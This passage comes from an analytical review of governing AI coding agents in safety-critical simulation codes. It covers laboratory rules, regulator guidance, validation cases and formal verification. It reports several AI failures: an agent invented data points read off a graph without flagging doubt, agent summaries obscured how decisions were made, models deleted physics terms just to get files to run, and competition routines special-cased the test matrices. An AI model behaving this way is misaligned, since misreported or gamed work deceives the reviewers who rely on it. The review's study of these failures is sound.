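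| Rule for AI contributions | Section cited | Subject in the 2008 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Each commit discloses how much AI contributed and in what way | Subpart 2.7, 203.2(c) | Managing versions and changes |
| Each commit links to a record of its purpose and design | Subpart 2.7, 401 | Traceable requirements |
| Logs of the agent's sessions stay with the code | Subpart 2.7, 402.1 and 404.3 | Verifying the design; acceptance testing |
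| An independent human reviews the work, and no agent can take that person's place | Subpart 2.7, 402.1 | Verifying the design |
| Every contribution runs through the full test suite | Subpart 2.7, 404 and 404.4 | Acceptance testing |
| The project rejects work that fails the tests or lacks the required records | Subpart 2.7, 202 | Reviews |
| The human developer is the author and is fully accountable | Part I, Requirement 3, 401 | Verifying programs used in design |

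Other agents may criticise the code before the human reviewer sees it, but their approval does not count. The team also treats code as defective if it adds bulk without making the program more useful, clearer or easier to test.

Most of these matches are reasonable, but the last is doubtful. In the 2008 edition, paragraph 401 covers how to show that a program gives correct results, not who counts as its author. Unless the 2017 edition changed that paragraph, the support for this rule comes mainly from the laboratory's own software plan, which makes the contributor responsible for the content of a change. Only authorised users can read that plan, so outsiders can't easily check this part of the argument.

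The authorship rule is still useful because it addresses the problem of an engineer signing off work by an agent they directed. Under Idaho's rules, that engineer is the author, so a second person has to do the independent review.

### What happened in two validation cases

The team tried the rules on two new validation cases, each based on an experiment published by another institution. Validation cases are a sensible place to start because the results can be compared with measurements. In both cases, the developer first asked the agent to read the paper, explain the data and the likely physics, and propose a plan.

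The first case used Anthropic's Claude Code with the Opus 4.6 model. The experimenters had irradiated lithium titanate, a candidate material for making tritium, then heated it slowly and measured how much tritium came out. Radiation damages the crystal, and the defects trap tritium. The defects also heal as the material gets hotter, which releases what they hold. The experimenters had published a model of this, so the agent's job was to put it into TMAP8. In words, the equation for trapped tritium is

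rate of change of C = (tritium being trapped) − (tritium escaping from traps) − kC

where C is the concentration of trapped tritium and k is the rate at which defects heal. The agent left out the last term, so healing a defect did not free its tritium. As a result, the simulation overestimated the amount still trapped and did not respond properly to the healing.

The original paper was ambiguous on this point, and the agent had reproduced the omission. Bhave and colleagues report that automated checks alone did not find the mistake, and that finding it took critical human review and extensive testing. Code verification would have been little help, because a manufactured solution built from the incomplete equation would have confirmed that TMAP8 solved that equation correctly. Someone had to think about the physics, and not just the paper, to realise that the equation was wrong.

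With the term in place and the published parameter values, the simulated release curve had a root mean square error of 23.1% against the measurements. The agent then helped set up an automatic search that adjusted eight parameters to fit the same measurements, and the error fell to 9.2%. This is calibration, so the lower figure is not an independent test of the model. The experimenters had irradiated samples to different degrees, but the team modelled only one, which had many defects. Using the fitted values to predict the release from another sample would have been a better test.

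The fitted values also suggest that good agreement with this curve would have been weak evidence that the equation was complete. At 700 K (about 430 °C), defects heal more than 500 times more slowly with the fitted values than with the published ones, yet the fit is better. Even with the published healing rate, most defects survived until after the main release of tritium.

The second case used OpenAI's Codex with ChatGPT 5.4 to model how a thin layer of oxide on tungsten affects the release of deuterium, a form of hydrogen. Nobody had published a model of the experiment, so the agent and the developer had to build one. The agent first treated the oxide as a separate region with a boundary between it and the tungsten. The developer judged this needlessly complicated, and together they quickly moved to a simpler, continuous version. After about 70 commits, the model reproduced the main trends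 for four oxide thicknesses, but the shape and height of some peaks still differed from the measurements.

During this work, the developer asked the agent to read experimental data off a published graph. The agent captured some of the trends, but it ignored some points, made up others and gave no sign of doubt. A person eventually extracted the data by hand. Such an error is more dangerous than an ordinary coding mistake because the data were the standard for judging the model. If the invented points had stayed in the file, the automated tests would have compared the simulation with them every time, and a good match would have looked like validation.

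These cases support the second view, since people found serious mistakes that the automated checks missed. They don't show how reliable the human review was. Nobody planted mistakes to see how many the reviewers would catch, as Knupp did in the Sandia trial, so there may be mistakes that everyone missed. The people who wrote the rules also tested them and reported the results. The agents mostly wrote input files, scripts, tests and documentation, so the study provides little evidence about an agent that writes a new solver. The work dates from spring 2026, and newer agents may make fewer of these mistakes.

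### Whether review can keep up

With an agent, a developer who knew little about the specific physical model completed a validation case in about six hours. A comparable case had previously taken an experienced contributor four or five days. Bhave and colleagues warn that this was not a controlled comparison. The tasks and the people were different, and the team does not say how long the independent review took.

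If the saving is even roughly right, review could become the bottleneck. Suppose a proper review takes one day. A developer who needs a week for each case keeps a reviewer busy one day in five, but one who needs six hours could finish six cases in a week, more than one reviewer can handle. Reviewers would probably respond by working faster, which would weaken the safeguard this view most depends on.

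Bhave and colleagues acknowledge that the burden on both the developer and the reviewer grows with the volume of code. In both cases the agents tended to produce overcomplicated work with unnecessary duplication, which they could simplify, but only when the developer thought to ask. The rule against useless bulk should help, as should breaking the work into smaller tasks, but neither would make it quicker to check whether a necessary piece of physics is right.

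The six-hour figure is also worrying because the developer may not know the physics well. The department's order requires qualified staff, but part of an agent's appeal is that it lets people work outside their speciality. The reviewer must then know the physics and be willing to disagree with a result that fits the data. Human review can miss errors that are much easier to check than a missing term in an equation. Bhave and colleagues themselves mention an analysis of papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, which found more than 100 invented citations in 53 papers. The authors and several reviewers had missed every one.

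Automated tests can take over some of the reviewer's work, but they help less if the model that wrote the code also wrote the tests.

### Logs that leave out the decisions

Session logs are supposed to let a later reader see how the code was developed. The raw logs are long files in a machine-readable format, so the agents also wrote summaries for people. Bhave and colleagues found that these summaries shortened or obscured the account of how the agents made their decisions.

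That is a serious defect in an audit record. The 2008 edition of NQA-1 requires design records to identify the important steps in the design process. A summary of the tritium case might record only that the agent implemented the published equation, but a reviewer would need to know that the paper was ambiguous and that the agent had chosen one reading of it.

The team's answer is to add instructions to AGENTS.md telling the agent to preserve important decisions and prompts. That may improve the summaries, but in the same study, agents overlooked written instructions during long sessions. The team therefore prefers to enforce mandatory rules with automatic checks that run when a developer submits a commit. Such a check can confirm that a log exists, but it can't easily determine whether a summary gives an accurate account of the choices behind the code.

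The complete logs are a better safeguard, as long as someone keeps them. They take up a lot of storage, and Bhave and colleagues suggest keeping recent logs in full and simplifying or compressing older ones. Lossless compression would do no harm, but simplification could remove details that an investigator later needs. That could be a problem for reactor or weapons codes, which people may use for decades.

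### Whether to control the agent as well as the code

Bhave and colleagues conclude that existing quality requirements, including NQA-1, are "largely compatible" with AI-assisted development when people interpret them appropriately. They leave standards bodies to decide whether the agent itself should be a controlled item, with its own qualification, fixed versions and approval for every change.

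The 2008 edition gives some grounds for saying yes. Its section on software tools requires a team to evaluate, test and accept any tool that affects the software's performance, and to keep it under version control. A tool that writes part of a simulation can affect how the simulation performs. The team must also assess how each change to a tool could affect the product, which would be hard with a commercial model that its supplier updates.

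The Idaho team sees little value in keeping the model version. Even a fixed version can give different answers to the same request, so keeping it would not let anyone reproduce the code. They suggest recording only which version contributed to each commit. A comparison with compilers supports their position. A compiler, which turns source code into a working program, affects that program every time someone rebuilds it, but an agent's contribution is fixed text once developers accept it, and they can review and test it like any other code.

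In that respect an agent resembles a programmer more than a compiler. But NQA-1 and the department's order require programmers to be trained and qualified, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be for a model. Idaho puts all the responsibility on the human author and reviewer. This makes sense if they can find the agent's mistakes, but the study has only two cases to show that they can. Engineers in some other safety-critical fields already qualify the tools that generate their code, which is closer to the third view.

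Recording the version is still worthwhile. If someone later discovered that a particular model often dropped terms from equations, the laboratory could find every commit that model had contributed to and check which predictions were affected. NQA-1 already requires that sort of follow-up for a known error.

### The case against a ban

Bhave and colleagues oppose banning AI in this work. They argue that researchers already use it and would continue in secret under a ban, without governance, disclosure or proper checks. They add that labelling AI contributions would let future developers keep AI-written code out of training data, so that models do not learn from one another's mistakes.

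The argument is plausible for an open-source project such as TMAP8, where contributors work on their own computers with whatever tools they like. But the study does not measure how people respond to a ban. A weapons laboratory also has more control, because scientists on a classified network can use only the models that the laboratory has installed. A rule that kept those models away from certain codes would be imperfect but much harder to evade.

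Disclosure has a similar weakness, because a check on each commit can require developers to fill in the field about AI but can't verify the answer. Someone willing to break a ban in secret could also leave AI out of the record, particularly if disclosure meant more paperwork and a slower review. Idaho's rules are more likely to work if honest disclosure adds little work or delay, but that is difficult to combine with stricter review for code that relies more heavily on AI.

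## Third view: keep AI out of critical code until its use is justified

People who hold the third view think that where an error could kill someone, a human should write the code until whoever wants to use AI has shown that its use is justified. The Idaho team instead took it for granted that AI would write code and asked how to supervise it. Under the third view, the fire-door company could let a coding agent plot its results or tidy its manual, but an engineer would write the boiling routine.

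On this view, a model could make fewer mistakes than the average engineer and still be a risk in critical code, because some of its mistakes could be ones that existing reviews and tests aren't designed to catch. Engineers have built those reviews and tests around decades of experience of how human programmers go wrong. They have only a few years' experience of language models, which keep changing.

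### NASA's recommendation

NASA's software engineering handbook comes closest to an official statement of this view. Its topic *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance* recommends that projects limit AI to non-safety-critical applications "until Agency policy evolves", unless the appropriate authority has approved a documented AI safety case and risk controls. The safety case must set out the hazards, the measures against them, the conditions in which the AI will operate and the remaining risk.

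This is a recommendation, and the exception could be wide. Later in the guidance, NASA tells managers that they can use AI "as safety critical code" if the project develops and vets a plan for developing, training and testing it. The project must also be able to explain why it is using AI there and whether anything else will check the AI's actions. But the same guidance warns that there is no provable way yet to certify AI for safety-critical roles, so an authority that approves a safety case today would be relying heavily on judgement.

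Most of the guidance concerns AI that runs inside a system. It calls for monitoring the AI in operation, watching for changes in its input data and cutting it off if it misbehaves. These measures don't make sense for a heat code that an agent has already finished writing. But the stated scope covers development as well as operation and includes agents that plan and use tools, so read literally, it includes a coding agent. The only direct connection to generated code is that NASA's rule on auto-generated source code is listed among the requirements the guidance extends. Applying the recommendation to an AI-written solver is therefore reasonable but goes beyond what NASA spells out here. NASA also has separate handbook topics on AI in software engineering and on auto-generated code.

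It is also unclear whether a simulation code would count as safety-critical. One of NASA's rules for such software applies to components that control, mitigate or contribute to a hazard, which fits a flight computer better than a design calculation. The fire-door simulation fell in a red cell of NASA's risk table because a wrong decision could kill people, but the program doesn't control anything. A restriction based on what software does in operation could therefore miss high-consequence simulation codes.

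### Code generators before language models

Engineers used programs to generate flight software code long before language models existed. Typically, an engineer draws a model of how a system should behave, often as a diagram of connected blocks, and a code generator translates the model into source code by fixed rules.

NASA (2022) requires the project manager to define an approach to automatic code generation that covers seven items. The current rules took effect in March 2022 and expire in March 2027. The table below summarizes each item and compares what it involves for the two kinds of tool.

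| What the approach must cover | Conventional generator | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying and validating the generator | Run it on reference models and check the code | Test requests cover a tiny part of what people might ask for |
| Controlling versions of the generator and its data | Keep the installed version and its settings | Difficult if the supplier updates the model |
| Describing the limits and allowable scope of generated code | Often a clearly separate part of the program | An agent may be able to edit every file |
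| Verifying and validating the code to the same standards as hand-written code | Same work as for hand-written code | Same work as for hand-written code |
| Comparing actual use with planned use | Generated files are easy to identify | Depends on people recording which code AI wrote |
| Governing manual changes to the code | Usually change the diagram and regenerate | People and agents routinely edit the same text |
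| Controlling the generator's input, its output and any changes to the output | Keep the diagram and the code | Keep the prompts, the files the agent read and the code |

According to the edition history in NASA's *SWE-146*, an earlier version required verification and validation of generated code but did not specify how strict they should be. The 2019 edition added that projects must use the "same software standards and processes as hand-generated code", and the 2022 edition kept that wording. Here NASA agrees with people who judge code by its behaviour, but it also wants evidence about the generator, which those people would consider unnecessary.

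The rules require a plan for checking a generator, but they set no standard for how well it must perform and leave the details of the plan to the project. NASA's guidance for the older edition does recommend checking every version of the generator that a project uses.

That older NASA guidance also explained that projects typically did not put fully generated code under version control, because they could always recreate it from the diagram. With a language model, the same prompt may produce different code later, so projects need to preserve the code itself. A separate rule, explained in NASA's *Auto-Generation Software Inputs*, requires suppliers to give the agency access to the models and data that went into a generator, partly so that NASA can later change those inputs and produce corrected code. Old prompts would help an investigator understand what the programmer wanted, but they might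 not reproduce the program.

Conventional code generators could cause trouble too. In a lesson from the International Space Station, NASA warned that using a generator called Matrix X could lead to serious problems if the project did not control versions of the tool and the generated code, or did not unit test that code. Editing the generated code by hand could make these problems worse.

### How a generator earns relief from checking

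Civil aviation has a formal way to decide how far to trust a code generator. DO-178C is the main standard for airborne software, and its companion, DO-330, covers the tools engineers use to make and check that software. According to *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025), DO-178C treats code generators as tools that can introduce errors into the aircraft's software. A company that wants to rely on a generator's output without fully verifying it by hand must qualify the generator under DO-330.

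Suppose a diagram specifies that a relief valve opens when the pressure exceeds 5 bar. The generator should write a line of code that compares the pressure with 5 and opens the valve if it is higher. Unless the generator is qualified, someone has to check that line against the diagram every time the team generates the code. According to *Building trust in a model-based automatic code generator*, published by Military Embedded Systems, a qualified generator's output must match the meaning of the input model exactly, with nothing left out or added.

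Qualification doesn't protect against a mistake in the diagram, so someone still has to check the diagram. If the engineer typed 50 bar instead of 5, a qualified generator would faithfully produce code that opens the valve far too late.

A company qualifies the generator once and benefits every time it uses it. Suppose qualification takes 200 days of work and saves the 20 days per release otherwise needed to compare the code with the diagram. The company breaks even after ten releases. But if the supplier replaced the generator after every four releases, and each new one needed full qualification, the company would spend 200 days to save 80.

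### Why a language model fits badly

A language model that changed every few months would have the same problem with costs. A laboratory can avoid this problem, though not others, by keeping its own copy of a model, as Los Alamos does with o3. It then has to go without improvements or start again with a newer model.

One reason for caution is that AI output varies. *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering* (2026) contrasts this with the needs of embedded software, which runs inside devices such as engine controllers and whose developers need predictable behaviour and a clear trail from requirements to code. In *AI-Based Tooling*, Charrier (2026), an engineer at the software company Wind River, similarly argues that a qualification process built on predictability doesn't suit a tool whose results are always approximate, and that a human has to stay in the loop until the standard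 changes. In the same slides, Charrier also asks how developers trained the AI and whether anyone can estimate its error rates or explain its decisions.

Variation may be the easier part to fix. A laboratory could freeze the model, its settings and the hardware, and perhaps get the same code from the same prompt every time. It still couldn't specify in advance the correct code for every possible prompt. Engineers can compare the generator's output with a diagram in a modelling language because the diagram has a defined meaning. A prompt such as "Add the boiling water to the heat code" is ambiguous, because the water might boil at one temperature or over a range, and the steam might escape or stay in the door. Several programs would satisfy the request, and some would be unsafe.

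Testing the model on many examples would give only statistical evidence. Suppose it wrote 1,000 test routines without a mistake. At 95% confidence, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, so a program with 1,000 generated routines might contain three bad ones. That estimate also assumes the real requests resemble the test requests, which is doubtful for new physics.

Under DO-330, developers can use a language model to generate code even if nobody can qualify it, but they must check its output as fully as code written by people. Aviation has always accepted human-written code after verification. The case for keeping AI out of critical code therefore also depends on the claim that people can't check its output well enough in practice.

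### Whether checking every output is enough

Well before language models could write programs, Denney and Fischer, two specialists in code generation, argued that engineers should not have to trust the generator. In *Extending Source Code Generators for Evidence-based Software Certification*, they said that verifying a realistic generator to the same level as the code it produces was infeasible. They proposed extending generators to supply evidence about the code, so that engineers would need to trust only a small, carefully designed core. *Generating Code Review Documentation for Auto-Generated Mission-Critical Software* describes AutoCert, a similar NASA tool that formally checks generated code against safety requirements and works with different generators.

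The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts part of this reasoning. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of civil aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that AI tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. It says an organisation that relies on an output in a safety-related activity without that verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

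The difficulty is with the word "fully". NASA's nearest equivalent is a rule that tests of safety-critical software must achieve 100% modified condition/decision coverage. Suppose a program sounds an alarm if the door is hot and either a smoke detector or a manual switch is on. The tests must show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself. Four well-chosen tests are enough, out of eight possible combinations. NASA also recommends that someone other than the developer design and run these tests, so that a misread requirement does not end up in both the code and the tests.

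That is demanding for control software but easy for a solver to meet. The line that updates the temperatures in the mug code does arithmetic and contains no decision, so any test that runs it satisfies the coverage rule for that line, even if the coefficient is doubled. A coding agent could reach 100% coverage of a simulation code and still leave a serious mistake in the physics. Fully checking a solver would require tests such as manufactured solutions, and someone would also have to confirm that the equations were right.

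The risk also grows with the amount of code. Suppose a routine has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a serious mistake, and checking catches nine out of ten such mistakes. Each routine then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of still containing one after checking. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one survives is about 5% in a program with 50 routines and about 39% in a program with 500. The odds would be the same if people wrote the 500 routines, but an agent makes it much easier to write that many, and hurried reviewers would probably catch fewer mistakes.

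This reply to Denney and Fischer is strongest where a laboratory lets agents produce large amounts of new code, and much weaker for a single boiling routine that two engineers have time to study. Limiting how much code AI writes might therefore achieve much of what a ban would. The reply also assumes that people do most of the checking, whereas AutoCert was an attempt to automate it.

Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, offer a more flexible way to set such limits. They sort uses of language models in safety-critical engineering by how independently the model acts, how much its output matters and how easily people can inspect that output. Even in a critical code, a model writing a short routine with a person approving each step would have little independence, and its output would be easy to inspect. They consider the models a significant source of risk without safeguards, but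 also warn against rejecting them without good reason.

### What official bodies have said about code

The US Department of Defense's *Leading Practices for Code Completion and Generation* tells software teams to use AI to assist human developers, not to replace them. It describes autonomous coding agents as "not yet ready for widespread adoption or mission-critical use" and leaves detailed rules for them until later. The guidance is undated, but one of its examples is Meta's Code Llama, an early coding model, so its assessment of agents is probably old.

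DoD wants teams to review AI output as they would a junior developer's work, and to decide who is accountable for it. It also recommends keeping the prompts because they help explain design decisions, even though the same prompt can give different results. The uses it lists as suitable are mostly low to moderate risk, such as scripts for setting up cloud servers, repetitive code and documentation. The list also includes test outlines, provided a person completes and corrects them. The weapons laboratories belong to the Department of Energy, so this guidance doesn't govern their codes.

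Aviation regulators have said less about code. EASA's conference paper gives a rule for AI tools, with examples that find patterns in large data sets, prioritise safety information or help identify emerging risks. The rule could easily cover a coding agent, but the paper never mentions programming. EASA's first regulatory proposal on AI, from November 2025, covers machine-learning systems and leaves generative AI for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. In June 2026 EASA released a broader concept paper for comment, and it has also listed trustworthy AI tools as a work item for 2024 to 2027.

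The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration's notice *Generative AI Tools and Services* makes the agency's staff responsible for reviewing AI-generated content and its contractors responsible for what they generate. These rules apply to the agency's own work and don't address whether an aircraft manufacturer may submit AI-written software.

In a report published in October 2024, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed how its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides apply to AI. It found them generally sufficient but identified some areas where more guidance could help, including software for safety-related applications. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the commission found its guides on developing, controlling and buying such software adequate for AI too, but said complementary guidance might be needed. That could be read as support for applying existing software rules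 to AI-written code, though the published summary doesn't address it.

NRC's account of its outside work on AI and its *Super Intelligence* page, both updated in November 2026, don't mention AI-written code. ("Super intelligence" is now the agency's term for AI in general, following an executive order.) They describe uses such as planning inspections and analysing documents. A company submitting a reactor safety analysis from an AI-written code would find no specific rule on these pages for or against it.

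More specific criteria may come from standards bodies. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion* (2026), from a workshop of a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, lists ISO 22440, an international standard with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The standard was still a draft in June 2026. It covers functional safety, which mainly concerns systems that must act correctly to prevent harm, so someone would still have to decide how to apply it to a code that only makes predictions.

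## Fourth view: require proof or exact checks of what the code computes

Tests cover only the cases that someone chose, and reviewers get tired. People who hold the fourth view would let a language model write the fire-door company's boiling routine, but they would want a program with fixed rules to confirm which equations the routine solves. Such a program gives the same result every time and checks the thousandth file as thoroughly as the first. It might check a mathematical proof or compare the code exactly with a trusted reference.

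Proof has a particular appeal for AI-written code because it doesn't rely on test cases that the code could recognise. Four of the five top-ranked routines in the QR factorisation competition contained special code that recognised the organisers' test matrices, whereas a proof can cover every possible matrix.

### What a proof can cover

A formal proof splits an argument into steps so small that a computer can check each one by rule. The part of the checker that people have to trust can be very short. Boldo, Clément and colleagues (2012), in *Trusting Computations*, mention one of 200 lines. Once the checker accepts a proof, people need to read only the statement it proves, so it doesn't matter whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the proof.

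For a numerical program, that statement can cover three things:

- Program logic: the program never reads outside its arrays, never overflows, always finishes, and does the arithmetic that the numerical method calls for.
- Rounding error: a computer usually keeps about 16 significant digits, and a proof can limit how much the lost digits add up to.
- Discretisation error: cutting space and time into pieces changes the answer, and a proof can show that this error shrinks at the designed rate.

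A convergence study estimates the discretisation error from a few meshes, whereas a proof covers every mesh that meets its conditions. Nobody could complete such a proof for the mug code with the doubled coefficient, because the line that updates the temperatures doesn't match the method.

### A program proved from equation to output

Boldo and colleagues proved all three things about a C program that simulates a vibrating string tied down at both ends. The physical model is the wave equation,

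∂²p/∂t² = c² ∂²p/∂x²

where p is how far the string has moved from rest and c is the speed of the wave. The program works out the next position of each point from its last two positions and its neighbours:

new pᵢ = 2pᵢ − old pᵢ + a (pᵢ₊₁ − 2pᵢ + pᵢ₋₁), with a = (cΔt/Δx)²

An earlier report, *Wave Equation Numerical Resolution* (Boldo, Clément and colleagues, 2011), explains how they did it:

1. They added comments to the program that state, as mathematics, what it should compute. This made the program about four times as long.
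2. A tool called Frama-C turned the program and its comments into 149 statements that needed proof.
3. Automatic provers dealt with 117 of these, mostly routine ones such as whether an array index stays in range.
4. The team proved the other 32 by hand with Coq, a program for writing and checking proofs.

The result is a limit on the total error:

error ≤ C₁(Δx² + Δt²) + C₂/Δt²

The first part is discretisation error and the second is rounding error. The limit holds if the exact solution is smooth enough and the distance the wave travels per time step is less than one slice by a fixed margin. A finer mesh reduces discretisation error but needs more steps, which increases rounding error. Coq could extract the values of C₁ and C₂ from the proof, so a user can work out when further refinement stops helping.

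Testing would have a hard time establishing the rounding limit. In a simple worst-case analysis, the possible error doubles at every step, and after about 53 steps it is as large as the wave itself. In fact most of the rounding errors cancel. Boldo and colleagues used this to show that after k steps the rounding error at any point is at most

78 × 2⁻⁵³ × (k + 1)(k + 2)

For a wave of height 1, that is about 9 billionths after 1,000 steps.

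The proof relies on a fact about a family of polynomials that has been proved only by hand, because checking it in Coq would have taken too much work. Without that fact, the proven limit on rounding error would be about four times as large. The proof covers the source code but not the compiler. In some examples, the true error is far below the limit.

The proof took a lot of effort. The main part of the program is a few dozen lines long, but the Coq files run to more than 16,000 lines, and tools generated a little under half of them. Boldo and colleagues wrote in 2012 that, given the effort involved, they did not plan to apply the approach to other equations at random. Much of the work is also specific to this equation and this method. Codes for explosions or re-entry must handle shocks, where the solution jumps, so a theorem that assumes a smooth solution would not apply to them.

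### Projects at Livermore and Pacific Northwest

US laboratories are now trying to make such proofs practical for production codes. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) describes two of its projects that won funding in 2025 from a joint programme of the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation.

Ignacio Laguna leads a four-year project on hypre and PETSc, two libraries that solve the large systems of linear equations inside many simulations. His team, working with the universities of Utah and Rochester, wants to predict before a calculation is run where it could overflow or divide by zero. The work includes simulating the low-precision arithmetic of AI chips, because the laboratory may move its codes to them.

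Mohit Tekriwal's project is closer to what Boldo and colleagues did. Many compilers turn source code into a common intermediate language called LLVM before producing machine code. The team plans to write its proofs about that language, so the same tools work whatever language the programmer used. One proof would show that the numerical method converges despite rounding, and another would show that the code carries out the method. The team will try this on hypre and on GenDiL, another library, with algorithms for fusion and plasma physics.

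Both descriptions are of planned work. The same programme has since supported *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026), a set of case studies from Livermore on using AI to turn mathematics into a form that a checker can read. Researchers elsewhere have already applied proof to more than the vibrating string. Fountoulakis and colleagues cite a proof of the correctness, accuracy and convergence of the Jacobi method, a simple way to solve linear equations by repeated correction.

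The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) compared how well 12 language models could prepare code for formal verification, which has long been a slow manual job. PNNL considers the project a success but gives no scores in its summary.

### Rebuilding the equations from an input file

Even a solver that has been proved correct can simulate the wrong physics if its input file is wrong. In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an exact check for input files for MOOSE, a widely used open-source simulation framework. The check takes much less work than a proof.

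The check is possible because a MOOSE input file lists each term of the equation in its own block. A heat problem might have one block for conduction, one for the change of temperature over time and one for a heat source. Song and colleagues wrote a table that gives the mathematical term for each type of block. A program that uses no language model reads the file, looks up each block and writes down the equation the file describes, along with its boundary conditions, starting values, coefficients and treatment of time.

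The program then compares the result with a list of what the file should contain. Each item on the list has a weight, and the fidelity score is

score = 1 − (weight of failed items) / (weight of all items)

A missing time term has a weight of 4 because it changes the type of equation. The weight is 3 for a wrong main term, 2 for the wrong type of boundary condition, 1 for a wrong value and 0.7 for a missing source.

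Under these weights, a file with a serious mistake can still pass the study's threshold of 0.85. Suppose a heat problem has a time term, a conduction term, a source, one starting condition, two boundary conditions and a conductivity, with a total weight of 14.7. A file that leaves out the time term scores 0.73 and fails. A file with the wrong conductivity scores 0.93 and passes, however wrong the value is. A file with no heat source scores 0.95 and also passes, although the source might be the only thing heating the object.

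#### How often the files ran but failed the check

Song and colleagues tested the system on 220 problems from seven areas of physics, each with a reference file written by an expert. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Additional tests used three weaker models, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

In the main comparison, each model could repair its files. One version of the system gave the model feedback only from trying to run the file, and the other showed it which parts of the equations did not match. The percentages below are shares of all 220 problems.

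| Model | Feedback | Ran | Ran and scored at least 0.85 | Ran but scored below 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Execution only | 83.2% | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Equations | 91.4% | 60.0% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Execution only | 82.3% | 42.3% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Equations | 86.8% | 56.8% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Execution only | 74.1% | 35.0% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Equations | 87.7% | 60.0% | 27.7% |

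With execution feedback alone, about half of the files that ran were below the threshold. Feedback about the equations reduced this to about a third, which is still far too many for a safety decision. The test for whether a file ran was also lenient, since a file counted if MOOSE started solving before the first error or showed no error for two seconds.

Execution feedback can make a file worse. If a block refers to a material property that the file doesn't define, the easiest way to remove the error message is to delete the block. In one elasticity problem, the model deleted the terms for stress in the material, and the score fell from 0.61 to zero. In a separate experiment, Song and colleagues told a model to make its files run. When asked to simulate a two-dimensional steel part that absorbs carbon as its temperature changes, the model produced a one-dimensional heat problem with no carbon,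 and MOOSE accepted the file.

The prompt for execution-only repair was deliberately vague and asked the model to fix any problems. A prompt that forbade deleting physics might have done better, so the comparison probably overstates the benefit of equation feedback. The models are also older than the best ones available in late 2026. Neither point affects the main finding that a successful run is weak evidence that the equations are right. Song and colleagues tested this directly by running 30 pairs of correct and deliberately altered files. All converged, so checking only that they ran caught none of the errors.

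#### What the score leaves out

The score doesn't show whether the mesh is fine enough, whether the solver converged, how large the discretisation error is or whether the model agrees with measurements. It also often stays high when numbers are wrong. Among 766 imperfect files that the models wrote without feedback, 12.5% had mistakes only in coefficients or materials, and their average score was 0.94. Song and colleagues therefore added a separate check of material values. Of the 176 files it could compare, 32 had the right structure but poor agreement on these values, the same kind of error as the mug's doubled coefficient.

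A more basic problem is that the list of correct items may be wrong in real use. The list used for the benchmark scores came from the experts' files, but in real use there is no expert file, so a language model writes the list from the user's request. If the model misunderstands the request, the feedback will push the input file towards the same misunderstanding. Song and colleagues found that files were more accurate when the model's list was more accurate. An engineer could reduce this risk by checking the list before the model writes the file, which would be much quicker than reviewing the file.

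The method also depends on MOOSE's format. Early trials on four similar systems were promising, but all four represent equations explicitly. In the mug code, the equation exists only as arithmetic on neighbouring slices, which no table could reliably translate.

### Proving the rules of a translation

For code that doesn't name its equations, one option is to control how the code is written. *ForTress* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for translation from Fortran to Python. The system uses a language model to write translation rules, then applies the rules without the model.

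A rounding function shows why this helps. Fortran's ANINT rounds halves away from zero, so 2.5 becomes 3. The obvious Python equivalent, np.round, rounds halves to the nearest even number, so 2.5 becomes 2. The two agree on most inputs, so tests can miss the difference. In the materials-modelling program Quantum ESPRESSO, this difference changed three components of a result from −4 to 4. Dai and colleagues gave models 50 snippets that used ANINT or a related function. Claude Opus 4.6 mistranslated 46.5 of them on average, and the newer Opus 5.5 mistranslated 34.5.

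Each ForTress rule specifies a pattern to look for in the Fortran, conditions for using the rule, and the Python to write. If no rule fits a piece of code, the translator reports it instead of guessing. The language model also writes formal descriptions of how the relevant parts of Fortran and Python behave, then tries to prove that each rule preserves the meaning of the code or to find a counterexample. Lean, another proof checker, checks the result. The model proved that the np.round rule was wrong, using 2.5 as the counterexample, then repaired the rule and proved the new version correct.

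Dai and colleagues applied ForTress to parts of 15 scientific packages, including one that processes nuclear data. The translated parts came to 105,631 lines of Fortran, and their output matched the original bit for bit in every test, under controlled conditions. The system built up 193 rules, which the team tracked in 188 audit records:

| Status | Records |
|---|---|
| Proved under the stated assumptions | 80 |
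| Proved, but only if extra conditions hold | 41 |
| Outside what the formal descriptions cover, or dependent on outside guarantees | 25 |
| Unfinished | 42 |

About a third of the records therefore have no completed proof. The extra conditions also matter. For example, one rule for selecting part of an array is correct only if the selection stays within bounds, which something other than the proof has to guarantee.

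People still have to check that the formal descriptions match how Fortran and Python behave, and that each formal statement matches the rule the translator uses. If they miss a difference, Lean's proof may be correct but apply to a rule the translator doesn't use. This review and a check of the assumptions took about one person-week.

The proofs also use exact arithmetic, whereas computers round. Opus 5.5 suggested translating ANINT another way, by adding 0.5 and rounding down. This is correct for positive numbers in exact arithmetic, but on a computer it fails for a number just below 0.5, because the sum rounds up to 1. A proof that assumed exact arithmetic would not reveal this mistake. *FloatLib* (2026), a library of verified floating-point arithmetic for Lean, could help proofs account for rounding.

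### Keeping the arithmetic fixed

In much simulation software, only a small part of the code does the scientific arithmetic. The rest stores and moves data and adapts the calculation to different machines. In November 2026, Aschmann, Dubey and colleagues proposed keeping the arithmetic fixed and letting language models write the rest (*Application-Defined Abstractions to Separate Numerical Intent from Computation Orchestration*).

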